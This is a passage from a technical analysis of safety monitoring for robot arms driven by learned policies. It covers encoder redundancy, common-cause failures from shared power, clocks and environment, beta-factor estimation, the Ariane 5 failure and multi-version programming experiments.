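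The exclusion also depends on correct assembly. A type examination confirmed it for HEIDENHAIN's ECA 4000 encoder, but only under specified operating conditions. Computer & Automation's *news from the field of functional safety* reports that these conditions cover the shaft and flange materials, surface finish, screw lengths, screw locking and tightening torques. A technician who replaces a motor and reuses an old screw may invalidate the safety claim without causing any alarm. The failure rate on the data sheet would stay the same because it does not include this fault.

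Frequent stops may also weaken the connection. IEC and SICK warn that motor brakes can subject an encoder to shocks beyond its specified limits, and SICK adds that the shocks can damage the disc or detach it. A robot whose policy causes a stop every hour could apply its brakes thousands of times a year. Its designer should check that the encoder can withstand that many shocks, or use the motors to slow the arm before the brakes close.

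### A second encoder on the same shaft

Two ordinary encoders can replace one safety encoder. In the arrangement DGUV recommends, each encoder feeds its own channel of the monitor, and the channels compare their results. The comparison detects a frozen, halved or reversed signal in either encoder, as long as the other still works.

Two encoders of the same model may contain the same software error and freeze together. SEW-EURODRIVE's *2-encoder concept (with MOVISAFE® CSA31A only)* therefore allows a pair of non-safety encoders to reach PL d or SIL 2 only if they are technologically diverse. The pair must demonstrably meet at least one of three criteria:

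- One encoder contains software and the other works entirely in hardware.
- Both contain software, but the software differs, for example because it runs on different operating systems.
- The encoders use different hardware, in which case SEW-EURODRIVE assumes that their makers programmed them in different development environments.

The first criterion gives the strongest protection, because an encoder without software cannot share a software error. The third is the weakest, because two encoders with different processors could still run the same faulty position calculation, compiled from the same source code. Rockwell Automation asks designers who seek SIL 3 with two encoders of the same type to consider whether the encoders are independent enough, but it does not set out a list of criteria like this one.

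Using two different types of encoder does not protect against a shared mechanical failure. If both encoders sit on one extension of the motor shaft and that extension breaks, both stop turning and their readings still match. SEW-EURODRIVE therefore also requires independent mounting, and Siemens does not accept two encoders on the same shaft as a remedy for shaft breakage. DGUV accepts a shared mounting if the designer can justify a fault exclusion for at least one of the encoders. Even with separate couplings, two encoders on the motor side cannot detect slip in the gearbox.

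### Encoders on both sides of the gearbox

The second encoder is better placed on the gearbox output, where it measures the joint angle directly. The monitor divides the motor angle by the gear ratio and compares the result with the joint angle. In the half-speed example, the joint turns at 14.3 degrees per second, but the speed calculated from the motor encoder is 7.2. With a tolerance of half a degree, the monitor detects the difference after about 70 milliseconds, when the tool has moved 17 mm.

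This arrangement also detects a broken encoder coupling on either side and a slipping gearbox. The tolerance has to allow for play and twist in the gearbox, and an error smaller than the tolerance goes undetected. At a reach of one metre, half a degree is about 9 mm, which the designer has to add to the safety margin. In Rockwell Automation's system, a tolerance of zero turns the comparison off, though a technician might take it for the strictest setting.

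A disagreement between the two encoders shows that something has failed, but not which encoder is wrong. *Functional Safety Analysis and Design of Sensors in Robot Joint Drive System* (2022) adds a third source, the magnetic Hall sensors that many motors already contain to start the rotor. These resolve only about 3 degrees on a motor with five pole pairs, but that is enough to identify the faulty encoder. The joint can then keep running on the other encoder, and it loses torque only if two sensors fail. A monitor that stops the arm at the first disagreement does not need the third source.

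Putting both measurements in one device makes them less independent. HEIDENHAIN's KCI 120 Dplus is a robot encoder that reads both the motor shaft and the gearbox output. ManufacturingTomorrow's *HEIDENHAIN’s Innovative Dual Encoder for Robots* (2021) describes it as one scanning head with two rotors and a single cable. The monitor can still detect a slipping gearbox by comparing the two readings. It should also detect a scanning head that has come loose and rotated, because both readings would shift by the same angle but the monitor divides only one of them by the gear ratio. An electronic fault in the head, a damaged cable or a fault in the encoders' power supply could affect both readings, so the head and the power supply each need their own diagnostics.

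Neither encoder can detect anything beyond the joint, such as a gripper that has slipped on its flange.

### Comparing the reading with the command or a known position

The monitor can also compare the measured position with the commanded one, as ABB's SafeMove does. If the encoder freezes while the commanded position changes at 14.3 degrees per second, the difference exceeds a 2-degree tolerance after 0.14 seconds.

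The comparison cannot detect the half-speed fault, because the drive follows the same wrong reading. It also misses a frozen encoder on a joint that should be standing still, because neither value changes. DGUV describes comparing expected and reported motor movement as difficult in practice, because it requires detailed knowledge of the drive and motor. It also describes the method as unsuitable where outside forces act on the axis, such as gravity on a vertical axis.

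A check at a known reference position can find errors that have built up. Beckhoff's *Calling a mastering test* describes this check on KUKA robots. The arm moves to a reference position, and the controller compares the current joint angles with values saved in KUKA's safety software. The check needs something physical at that position, such as a switch, to confirm that the arm is there. Otherwise the arm would use its faulty encoders to find the position, and the angles would match despite the error. Someone also has to enter the reference correctly, and SEW-EURODRIVE warns that a wrong one can disable the safety functions that use absolute position.

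A coupling that slips just after a morning test could go undetected until the next day, so the test is useful alongside continuous checks but cannot replace them.

The table compares the remedies for three faults. It assumes that the reference check uses a physical switch at the joint.

| Remedy | One encoder signal freezes | Encoder coupling breaks | Gearbox slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-cosine check | Usually found once the joint moves | Missed | Missed |
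| One encoder with two position values | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Two encoders on the motor shaft | Found | Found if each has its own coupling | Missed |
| Encoders on both sides of the gearbox | Found | Found | Found |
| Comparison with the command | Found only during commanded motion | Found only during commanded motion | Missed |
| Check at a reference position | Found at the next test | Found at the next test | Found at the next test |

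For an arm controlled by an uncertified policy, encoders on both sides of the gearbox give the strongest case for independent sensing, because that case doesn't depend on a technician having tightened one screw correctly. A single safety encoder can still meet PL d if the mechanical fault exclusion is sound.

### Cameras and scanners that also guide the policy

The same problem arises when a robot uses cameras or laser scanners to detect people. Suppose the example arm may move at 2 m/s when nobody is near but must slow to 250 mm/s when someone approaches. The policy uses a camera to find parts, and the monitor uses the same one to look for people.

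If the camera keeps sending its last image of an empty cell, the policy keeps working and the monitor keeps allowing full speed. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and a tool moving towards the person at 2 m/s get 3.6 metres closer in one second. The old image is still valid, like a frozen sine-cosine pair, but the monitor could detect the freeze by switching a small lamp in the camera's view on and off in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the images show the same pattern. This test would not reveal a dirty patch on the lens, glare in one corner or a person hidden behind a stack of boxes.

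Sharing is easier to justify if the sensor belongs to the safety system. A safety-rated scanner can send the policy a copy of its data, as long as the policy cannot change the scanner's protective zones or delay its stop signal. The scanner then meets the required performance level whatever the policy does with the copy. If the monitor instead relies on the policy's camera, the camera and the software that recognises people both become part of the safety function and have to meet its performance level.

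SEW-EURODRIVE wrote its diversity criteria for encoders, but the same reasoning applies to sensors that detect people. Two cameras of the same model, mounted side by side, may have the same software fault, and the same glare may cause both to miss a person. A camera and a laser scanner in different corners of the cell are less likely to fail together, because they use different physical principles and have different blind spots.

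A camera on the arm's wrist has a further weakness that a joint encoder lacks, because the policy decides where the camera points. A bad command can turn it away from a person while moving the tool towards them. A sensor that detects people should therefore be fixed to the cell, or cover the whole danger area in every position the arm can reach.

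## Common-cause failure through power, timing and environment

Encoders on both sides of a gearbox can still fail together if they share a power supply, and so can the computers. A voltage spike, a hot cabinet or a crushed cable can affect the motion controller and the monitor at once, even if each has its own sensors and neither can write to the other's memory.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, split common-cause failures into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several units to that cause. If a fan seizes in a cabinet shared by the monitor and the task controller, the seized fan is the root cause and the shared cabinet is the coupling factor. A better fan would seize less often, but putting the monitor in a separate cabinet removes the coupling and also protects against heat sources that nobody foresaw.

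### Too much voltage, or too little

Robot controllers typically reduce a 24 V supply to a few volts for their chips. Suppose one regulator in the example arm supplies 3.3 V to both the motion controller and the monitor. If the regulator's switching transistor fails as a short circuit, the full 24 V can reach every chip. Nobody can predict how the chips will then fail, and some may leave the output that permits motion switched on.

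In a brown-out, the voltage sags too low for the chips to work reliably but not low enough to switch them off. At 2.7 V a processor might keep running but misread its memory, so the motion controller could send a wrong setpoint while the monitor misjudges the speed. If the motors and the logic share a supply, a faulty target that makes all six joints accelerate together also draws the most current, so the voltage may sag just when the monitor has to act. Hard braking pushes the voltage up instead, because slowing motors feed energy back into the supply.

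The usual defence is a voltage supervisor, a small separate circuit that switches off the motion output when the voltage leaves a set range. For chips that work between 3.0 and 3.6 V, the limits might be 3.1 and 3.5 V. The supervisor needs its own reference voltage, and it has to survive the fault it detects, so one that burns out at 6 V can't protect against 24 V. IEC 61508-7, a catalogue of techniques, lists overvoltage protection and power-down, both with a safety shut-off, as well as checks on secondary voltages such as the regulator's output.

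The standard allows some shared supplies. Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety* cites clause 7.6.2.7 of IEC 61508-1, under which a control system and a safety system treated as independent must not share a supply whose failure could make both fail dangerously. Loss of the 24 V input stops the example arm, so that failure is acceptable. The designer must still show that overvoltage and brown-out also stop the arm before the shared regulator is acceptable.

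### A clock that runs slow or fast

The monitor's processors time Δ*t*, the time step in its speed calculation, by counting the ticks of an oscillator and treating a fixed number of them as 4 ms. If the oscillator runs at *r* times its proper rate, that count takes 4/*r* ms.

Suppose the monitor's two processors share a clock that runs slow, at *r* = 0.8, while the motion controller has its own clock. A nominal 4 ms monitor cycle then lasts 5 ms. A tool moving at a permitted 240 mm/s covers 1.2 mm per cycle, but both processors divide by 4 ms and get 300 mm/s. Because they agree, comparing their results does not reveal the fault, and the arm stops unnecessarily. This speed error is on the safe side, but a slow clock also lengthens every time limit. A 20 ms timeout lasts 25 ms, and in the extra 5 ms the arm can travel 10 mm at its top speed of 2 m/s.

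A fast clock is more dangerous, especially if the motion controller shares it. The motion controller uses the same ticks to space its setpoints, so a commanded speed *u* becomes a true speed of *r* × *u*. The monitor's timing error then cancels the motion controller's:

calculated speed = (*r* × *u*) / *r* = *u*

The monitor therefore calculates the commanded speed however wrong the clock is.

| Rate of the shared clock (*r*) | Real length of a "4 ms" cycle | Commanded speed | True speed | Speed calculated by both monitor processors |
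|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 ms | 240 mm/s | 192 mm/s | 240 mm/s |
| 1.0 | 4.0 ms | 240 mm/s | 240 mm/s | 240 mm/s |
| 1.25 | 3.2 ms | 240 mm/s | 300 mm/s | 240 mm/s |

In the last row the arm breaks the 250 mm/s limit and nothing stops it, although the policy's command was harmless.

Ordinary clock drift is too small to cause errors of this size. A quartz oscillator usually stays within about 100 parts per million, an error of 0.025 mm/s at the speed limit. A large error requires a fault, for example in the circuit that multiplies the crystal's frequency up to the processor's speed. A clock can also stop completely, which freezes both processors and may leave the motion output on.

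A watchdog can catch all of these faults if it has its own time base. A watchdog that counts the ticks of the clock it supervises stops when that clock stops. IEC lists watchdogs with and without a time window. Without a window, the processor only has to signal the watchdog before a deadline, so the watchdog catches a stopped or slow clock but misses a fast one, whose signals arrive early. A watchdog with a window also rejects early signals. If it accepts a signal only between 3.6 and 4.4 ms after the previous one, cycles of 3.2 ms and 5.0 ms both cause a stop.

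Some error can still go undetected. With a cycle of 3.6 ms, the tool can move at 278 mm/s while the monitor calculates 250 mm/s. Comparing the tick counts of two separate oscillators over one second reduces this error to well under 1%.

A monitor with its own oscillator can still share a timing fault with the task controller. Many motion networks synchronise the clocks of drives and controllers to one reference. If the monitor takes Δ*t* from that network time, an error in the reference affects it too.

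### Heat, interference, vibration and damaged cables

When a cabinet overheats, every chip inside gets closer to the temperature at which its timing becomes unreliable. The computer that runs the policy may be the largest heat source in the cabinet. IEC's list of defences includes temperature sensors, fan control, staggered warnings and a thermal fuse that triggers the safety shut-off. A voltage spike leaves no time for a warning, but heat usually builds up over minutes, so a sensor can stop the arm well before the chips reach their limits.

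Electrical interference comes mostly from the drives, which switch the motor current thousands of times a second. Each switching edge can induce a voltage in nearby wires. If the signal wires of both monitor channels share a duct with a motor cable, one burst of interference can disturb both channels. Designers keep power lines away from signal lines, leave space between redundant lines, and add shielding and filters. They can also send a signal on two wires that must always have opposite values. Interference that pushes both wires high produces an invalid combination, and the receiver stops the arm.

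Vibration loosens connectors and cracks solder joints. Two identical boards on the same arm are likely to crack at the same joint after a similar number of hours. Moving the electronics off the arm reduces the vibration, and locking connectors and vibration tests address much of the remaining risk.

A single damaged cable can defeat two channels if it carries the wires of both. A clean break is harmless if current has to flow before the arm may move, but if a joint crushes the cable and presses both wires against a 24 V conductor, both channels can show "motion permitted" permanently. Routing the wires separately prevents this. If they must share a cable, the channels can switch their signals off at different times, for about a millisecond each. A wire that stays high while its own signal is switched off, or drops while the other channel's is, has a short circuit.

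Using different components in the two channels helps against most of these causes, since different chips rarely share the same weak point. But Hauge and colleagues mention that technicians who maintain many types of device become less familiar with each and may make more mistakes.

### The beta factor and the benefit of a second channel

The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channel because of a shared cause. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, credits the engineer Karl Fleming with introducing it in 1974. Fleming's example was a pair of backup diesel generators, with a beta of 13.3% derived from operating experience at American nuclear plants.

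Take two identical monitor channels, either of which can stop the arm alone. Each develops dangerous faults that its self-tests miss at a rate *L*, and technicians test both fully every *T* hours. Shared causes disable both channels at a rate of β*L*. The remaining faults occur independently, at a rate of (1 − β)*L* in each channel. The probability that one channel fails this way between two tests is about (1 − β)*LT*, so the probability that both do is (1 − β)²*L*²*T*². Dividing by *T* turns this into an hourly rate, and adding the shared term gives:

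PFH = β*L* + (1 − β)²*L*²*T*

The table uses *L* = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (*T* = 8,760 hours).

| Beta | Shared term | Independent term | PFH | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 times |
| 0.02 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 0.10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
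| 0.15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 times |

The shared term is the larger one once beta exceeds roughly *LT*, which is just under 1% here. Above that, more frequent testing has little effect; at a beta of 0.10, testing monthly instead of yearly would lower the PFH by only 6%. Reducing beta from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the PFH almost sixfold, from the PL d range to the PL e range.

Shared conditions can also make double failures more likely in ways that beta does not represent. According to a common rule of thumb, the failure rate of electronics doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. If the cabinet runs 30 °C too hot all year, *L* rises eightfold and the independent term 64-fold. With a beta of 0.10, the PFH becomes 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is outside the PL d range, even though many of the double failures are still two separate events.

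### Causes that also reach the motion controller

Beta describes causes that the monitor's two channels share, but it leaves out the motion controller. A cause that affects all three can create a demand on the monitor and disable it at the same moment.

If a burst of interference freezes both monitor channels but leaves the motion controller working, the arm carries on normally, and frequent self-tests will usually find the fault before the next demand. If the burst also makes the motion controller send a wildly wrong setpoint, the demand occurs at the same time as the fault, so the self-test always comes too late.

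Such events may also be missing from the monitor's PFH. A maker calculates that figure for a specified range of voltage and temperature. If a fault elsewhere in the robot pushes a shared supply outside the range, the designer of the robot has to add the resulting failures separately:

accident rate ≈ β*L* + (1 − β)²*L*²*T* + *C*

Here *C* is the rate at which causes outside the monitor produce a dangerous motion and disable both channels. With a beta of 0.01, the monitor's own terms add up to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the shared regulator fails with too high a voltage at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the designer assumes that every such failure produces a dangerous motion and disables both channels, *C* is about five times the sum of those terms. A voltage supervisor that works in 99% of cases reduces *C* to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

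Hauge and colleagues describe a fire in the oil industry during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. This looked like a typical common-cause failure, but investigators then found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues argue that such a shared component should ideally have its own entry in the reliability model. A shared regulator or clock should also have its own entry, because a designer can usually estimate its failure rate directly instead of including it in beta.

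IEC 61508-6 also covers a shock model for causes that arrive as sudden events. If shocks arrive at a rate *m* and each disables any given channel with probability *q*, they disable both channels at a rate of *mq*². One voltage spike every 1,000 hours, with a 1% chance of disabling each channel, gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If every spike were strong enough to disable both channels, the rate would be 10⁻³ per hour, so the strength of the spikes matters far more than their number.

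### The 65-point checklist and IEC's estimate of beta

Few designers have enough failure records to measure beta, so the standards use checklists. ISO 13849-1 awards points for measures against common-cause failure and requires at least 65 out of 100 for Categories 2, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
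| Physical separation between signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overcurrent and similar | 15 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| A failure analysis that considers common causes | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failure | 5 |

A measure earns all its points or none. Two identical processors with separate wiring, overvoltage protection, good shielding and suitable environmental tests reach exactly 65, without any diversity or failure analysis. A design with neither separate signal paths nor overvoltage protection can still score 70, although other requirements may rule it out. Once a design passes, the standard's simplified method assumes a beta of 2%, whether the design scored 65 or 100.

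The estimate in IEC 61508-6 is finer. Govardhan Rao describes 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including separation, diversity, training and environmental tests. Engineering judgement, not failure data, determined the points for each. The total gives a value of beta:

| Score | Beta for logic | Beta for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
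| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |

The method also gives credit for fast self-tests. Shared causes such as heat may disable one channel some time before the other, and a test that finds the first failure can stop the arm before the second. The designer therefore calculates two scores, using *X* for points that testing makes more valuable and *Y* for the rest:

*S* = *X* + *Y*

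*S*_D = *X*(*Z* + 1) + *Y*

The score *S* determines β for failures that the self-tests miss, and *S*_D determines β_D for failures they can detect. *Z* ranges from 0 to 2, depending on how thorough and frequent the tests are. A logic unit with *X* = 40 and *Y* = 35 has an *S* of 75, so β is 1%. With the best tests (*Z* = 2), *S*_D is 155 and β_D is 0.5%. The total common-cause rate is β times the rate of undetected dangerous failures plus β_D times the rate of detected ones.

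The steps between beta values are wide. Hauge and colleagues point out that better separation alone may leave beta unchanged, because a designer usually has to improve several answers to reach the next value. The logic unit above could gain 40 points and still have a beta of 1%.

### Field evidence on beta

Hauge and colleagues also tested the usual assumptions against some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics had missed. Among 1,746 process transmitters, which measure quantities such as pressure and level, they found 112 such failures, 32 of them in common-cause events. That is 29%, but they suggested a beta of 15% because the failures did not always affect the same safety function. The industry's data handbook had assumed 6%. They also suggested raising beta from 5% to 12% for shutdown valves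 and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers.

All seven suggested beta values are above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for sensors and final elements. These figures do not transfer directly to a robot. Offshore equipment has to withstand salt water and may go months between full tests, while a robot's monitor can compare its channels every few milliseconds. The results also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause events at all for certain equipment. Still, the values are based on real failures, which gives a designer good reason to check whether a PFH still meets its target with a beta of 10 or 15%.

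Govardhan Rao criticises the checklist on different grounds, after examining 30 common-cause events from the train maker Alstom's safety reports. Operational causes such as poor documentation, training and maintenance accounted for 63% of the events, design for 34% and the environment for 3%. But the IEC scoring gives defences against design causes 52% of the weight and defences against operational causes only 20%. A system with no operational defences can still get a beta of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors.

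Govardhan Rao also says that the checklist often gives conservative (too high) values of beta, but the offshore data suggest that its values are too low. The 30 railway events can't resolve this, because we know the causes of those common-cause failures but not their share of all failures. The point about operational causes applies more clearly to robots. A technician who fits the wrong supply module to every robot in a cell, or ties separated cables back together after a repair, can undo the measures that earned points on the checklist.

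### The analysis in the third edition, applied to the example arm

In the third edition of IEC 61508, the 2025 draft of Part 6 adds ways to estimate beta for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors. Both are closer to a modern robot monitor than two separate cabinets are. The draft also has a section on safety systems that share elements, with the collision risk from a two-legged nursing robot as its example.

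IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 adds Annex E, on common-cause failure analysis. The annex is normative, so its requirements are binding, while the guidance on beta in Part 6 is only informative. It covers the method, how common-cause failures propagate, the architecture, the analysis and "common cause initiators", the events that start such failures. The draft includes a table of initiators but does not present it as complete.

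We can use the same elements to analyze the example arm briefly. We assume the worst arrangement, in which the motion controller and both monitor channels share one 24 V input, one 3.3 V regulator and one clock. The table shows which units each initiator reaches.

| Initiator | Possible effect on the motion controller | Possible effect on both monitor channels | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 V input fails completely | Stops sending setpoints | Lose power, which switches off the motion output | None needed, because the brakes clamp |
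| The regulator passes 24 V to the chips | Sends any command | Fail with the motion output on | Supervisor that survives 24 V and cuts the motion output |
| The 3.3 V supply sags to 2.7 V | Sends a wrong setpoint | Miscalculate speed or position | Supervisor with a lower limit and its own reference |
| The clock runs 25% fast | Moves the tool at 300 mm/s instead of 240 | Calculate 240 mm/s | Watchdog with a time window and its own time base |
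| The clock stops | Stops sending setpoints, and the drives may continue the last motion | Freeze with the motion output on | Watchdog with its own time base |

Four of the five initiators can create a dangerous motion and disable the monitor at the same time, so this arrangement fails the independence test for shared supplies unless the defences work. Giving the monitor a separate regulator and clock would be better, because it could still respond after a fault in the motion controller's regulator or clock, and a fault in the monitor's regulator or clock would not also cause a bad command.

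The designer then has to repeat the analysis for the defences. If the watchdog takes its power from the regulator that fails, it may fail along with the processors. The supervisor and the watchdog should therefore run from the 24 V input through their own small regulators, and each should be able to switch off the motion output independently of both processors. The 24 V input is still shared, and it too can fail high. Protective extra-low-voltage supplies, the usual type for such circuits, limit their output to 60 V even with an internal fault, so the supervisor, the watchdog and the switches they control have to withstand 60 V or fail with the motion output off.

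## Coincident failures from shared design, data or training

Separate power supplies, clocks and cabinets protect the monitor only against physical causes of failure. If a technician enters the same wrong number in the motion controller and the monitor, or two programmers make the same mistake, both systems can fail at once even though every component is working.

### Data that someone enters once

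A technician usually enters the example arm's tool length, joint calibration and payload once, and the software copies them to both the motion controller and the monitor. The planner and the monitor may also read their zone coordinates from the same file. The table gives an example error for each value and a test that would reveal it.

| Shared value | Example error | Result | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
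| Tool length | 100 mm too short | The tool reaches 100 mm further than the monitor calculates | Turn the tool about its supposed tip and see whether the real tip stays still |
| Joint calibration | Base joint 2 degrees out | At a reach of one metre, the tool is 35 mm to one side of its calculated position | Move the joint to a fixed mark on the base |
| Payload | A 5 kg part entered as 1 kg | The arm needs more distance to stop than the designer allowed | Trigger a stop at full speed with the heaviest part and measure the distance |
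| Zone coordinates | Boundary plane 200 mm too far out | The planner uses the forbidden space and the monitor permits it | Drive the arm slowly to the plane and measure the remaining gap |

Configuration locks such as FANUC's prevent unnoticed changes, but they also preserve any wrong value, so the technician has to test the values on the real arm before locking them. The test must not rely on the value it checks. For example, the tool position on the controller's screen can't be used to check the tool length, because the controller calculates the position from that length.

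Turning the tool avoids this problem. The technician places the tip against a fixed pin and commands the arm to turn the tool through 90 degrees without moving the tip. If the controller calculates the tip position as 100 mm short of the real one, the tip swings 141 mm away from the pin. Even a 10 mm error moves it 14 mm, which is easy to see.

The technician can then record a checksum of the tested configuration. If the checksum differs after a policy update, a safety value has changed and the technician has to repeat the tests. Having two people enter the values separately also catches typing errors, but not an error in a drawing that both copied.

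A locked value can also go out of date. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes tests of a learned controller with a safety shield, a monitor that overrides actions it predicts will be unsafe. The shield uses the system's mass and braking force to predict the system's stopping distance. When these changed and the shield kept the old values, collisions occurred, mainly with high mass or weak brakes. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions across the range tested. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because it allowed for the longer stopping distance.

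### Two identical computers on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two inertial reference systems, computers that work out a rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active and the other was a running backup, with identical hardware and software. They failed as follows:

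1. A routine for aligning the sensors before lift-off kept running during the flight. Ariane 4 had needed this so that operators could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large for a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767.
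3. The conversion to an integer failed, and the backup computer shut itself down. The active computer did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle.
4. The active computer sent diagnostic data, which the main flight computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and left them unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the computers' specification, so nobody tested the computers against it. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

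The Board also criticises a culture of designing only for random hardware failures. Switching from one computer to its backup makes sense if a component in the first has broken, but it cannot help when both run the same faulty program on nearly the same inputs. A robot monitor with two processors has the same weakness if both run the same software, because comparing their results reveals a memory error in one of them but not a mistake in the program.

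The Board suggests that Ariane's computers could have continued to send their best estimates, but a robot can usually stop, so a monitor that meets an unexpected error should halt and let the arm stop. A software fault that causes no error message is more dangerous. Suppose the monitor stores position in tenths of a millimetre as a signed 16-bit integer, so the largest position it can hold is 3,276.7 mm, and a company then mounts the arm on a five-metre track. If the program replaces any larger value with the maximum, a common way to avoid a crash, the calculated position stays at 3,276.7 mm while the arm keeps moving. The tool could then pass a boundary plane four metres along the track without triggering a stop. The monitor would also fail to detect any speed along the track beyond that point, and its two processors would give the same results throughout.

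### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the second program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Working alone and choosing their own algorithms, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment.

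Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases, but the failures were far from independent. The table compares the observed results with those expected from the programs' individual failure rates if failures were independent.

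| Measure | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which two or more programs failed | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Average probability that both programs in a pair fail | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cases in which programs 8 and 20 both failed | 0.3 | 323 |

Programs 8 and 20 came from different universities. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20 also failed each time, so using program 20 as a second channel would have caught none of program 8's failures.

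Some programmers made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. When they do, the angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies at one end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those occasions. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

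Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of writing multiple versions, and several of his former students sharply criticized the result. They blamed a casual classroom process, inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with reported failure rates. The critics' latest study had not tested for statistical independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. The results of a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities were also inconsistent with independent failures.

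The reply is convincing on the main point, although all these experiments used students. The experiments' small scale matters less for a robot monitor, because a speed or zone check is itself a small program.

Diversity still helped, as the average pair failed together about 54 times less often than the average single program failed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that majority-voting groups of three programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is weak evidence about the particular pair in a robot.

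Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But if one model writes both the robot's planner and its monitor, the two programs may share errors that come from that model.

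### Why average failure rates do not multiply

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation for such results in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*. Their model assumes that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives:

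P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice even programs written entirely separately fail together more often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input:

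P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula also holds for two particular finished programs. The formula also applies to the pairing of a policy that makes dangerous errors with a monitor that misses them.

Suppose 99% of the example arm's situations are ordinary and 1% are hard, perhaps because of glare or an unfamiliar part. Suppose also that the policy and the monitor fail independently within each group.

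| Situation | Share | Policy errs | Monitor misses the error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 100% | 0.00199 | 0.0011 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the true probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 46 times as high. The covariance accounts for nearly all of the true probability. If the arm meets one new situation a minute, it has an accident about once a week instead of once every ten months.

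The hard situations are rare, but half of the policy's errors occur in them. The monitor therefore misses 5% of the policy's errors, although a test on randomly chosen situations would put its miss rate at 0.11%. Cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold in hard situations would lower the accident rate by 90%, while the same improvement in ordinary situations would lower it by only 0.1%.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose dim light is hard for the policy, glass is hard for the monitor, and each occurs in a different 1% of situations. With the same averages as before, the probability that both fail is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than if their failures were independent. This is the best argument for giving a monitor different sensors and methods from the policy's. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and that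 designers have to measure the dependence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for extremely reliable systems.

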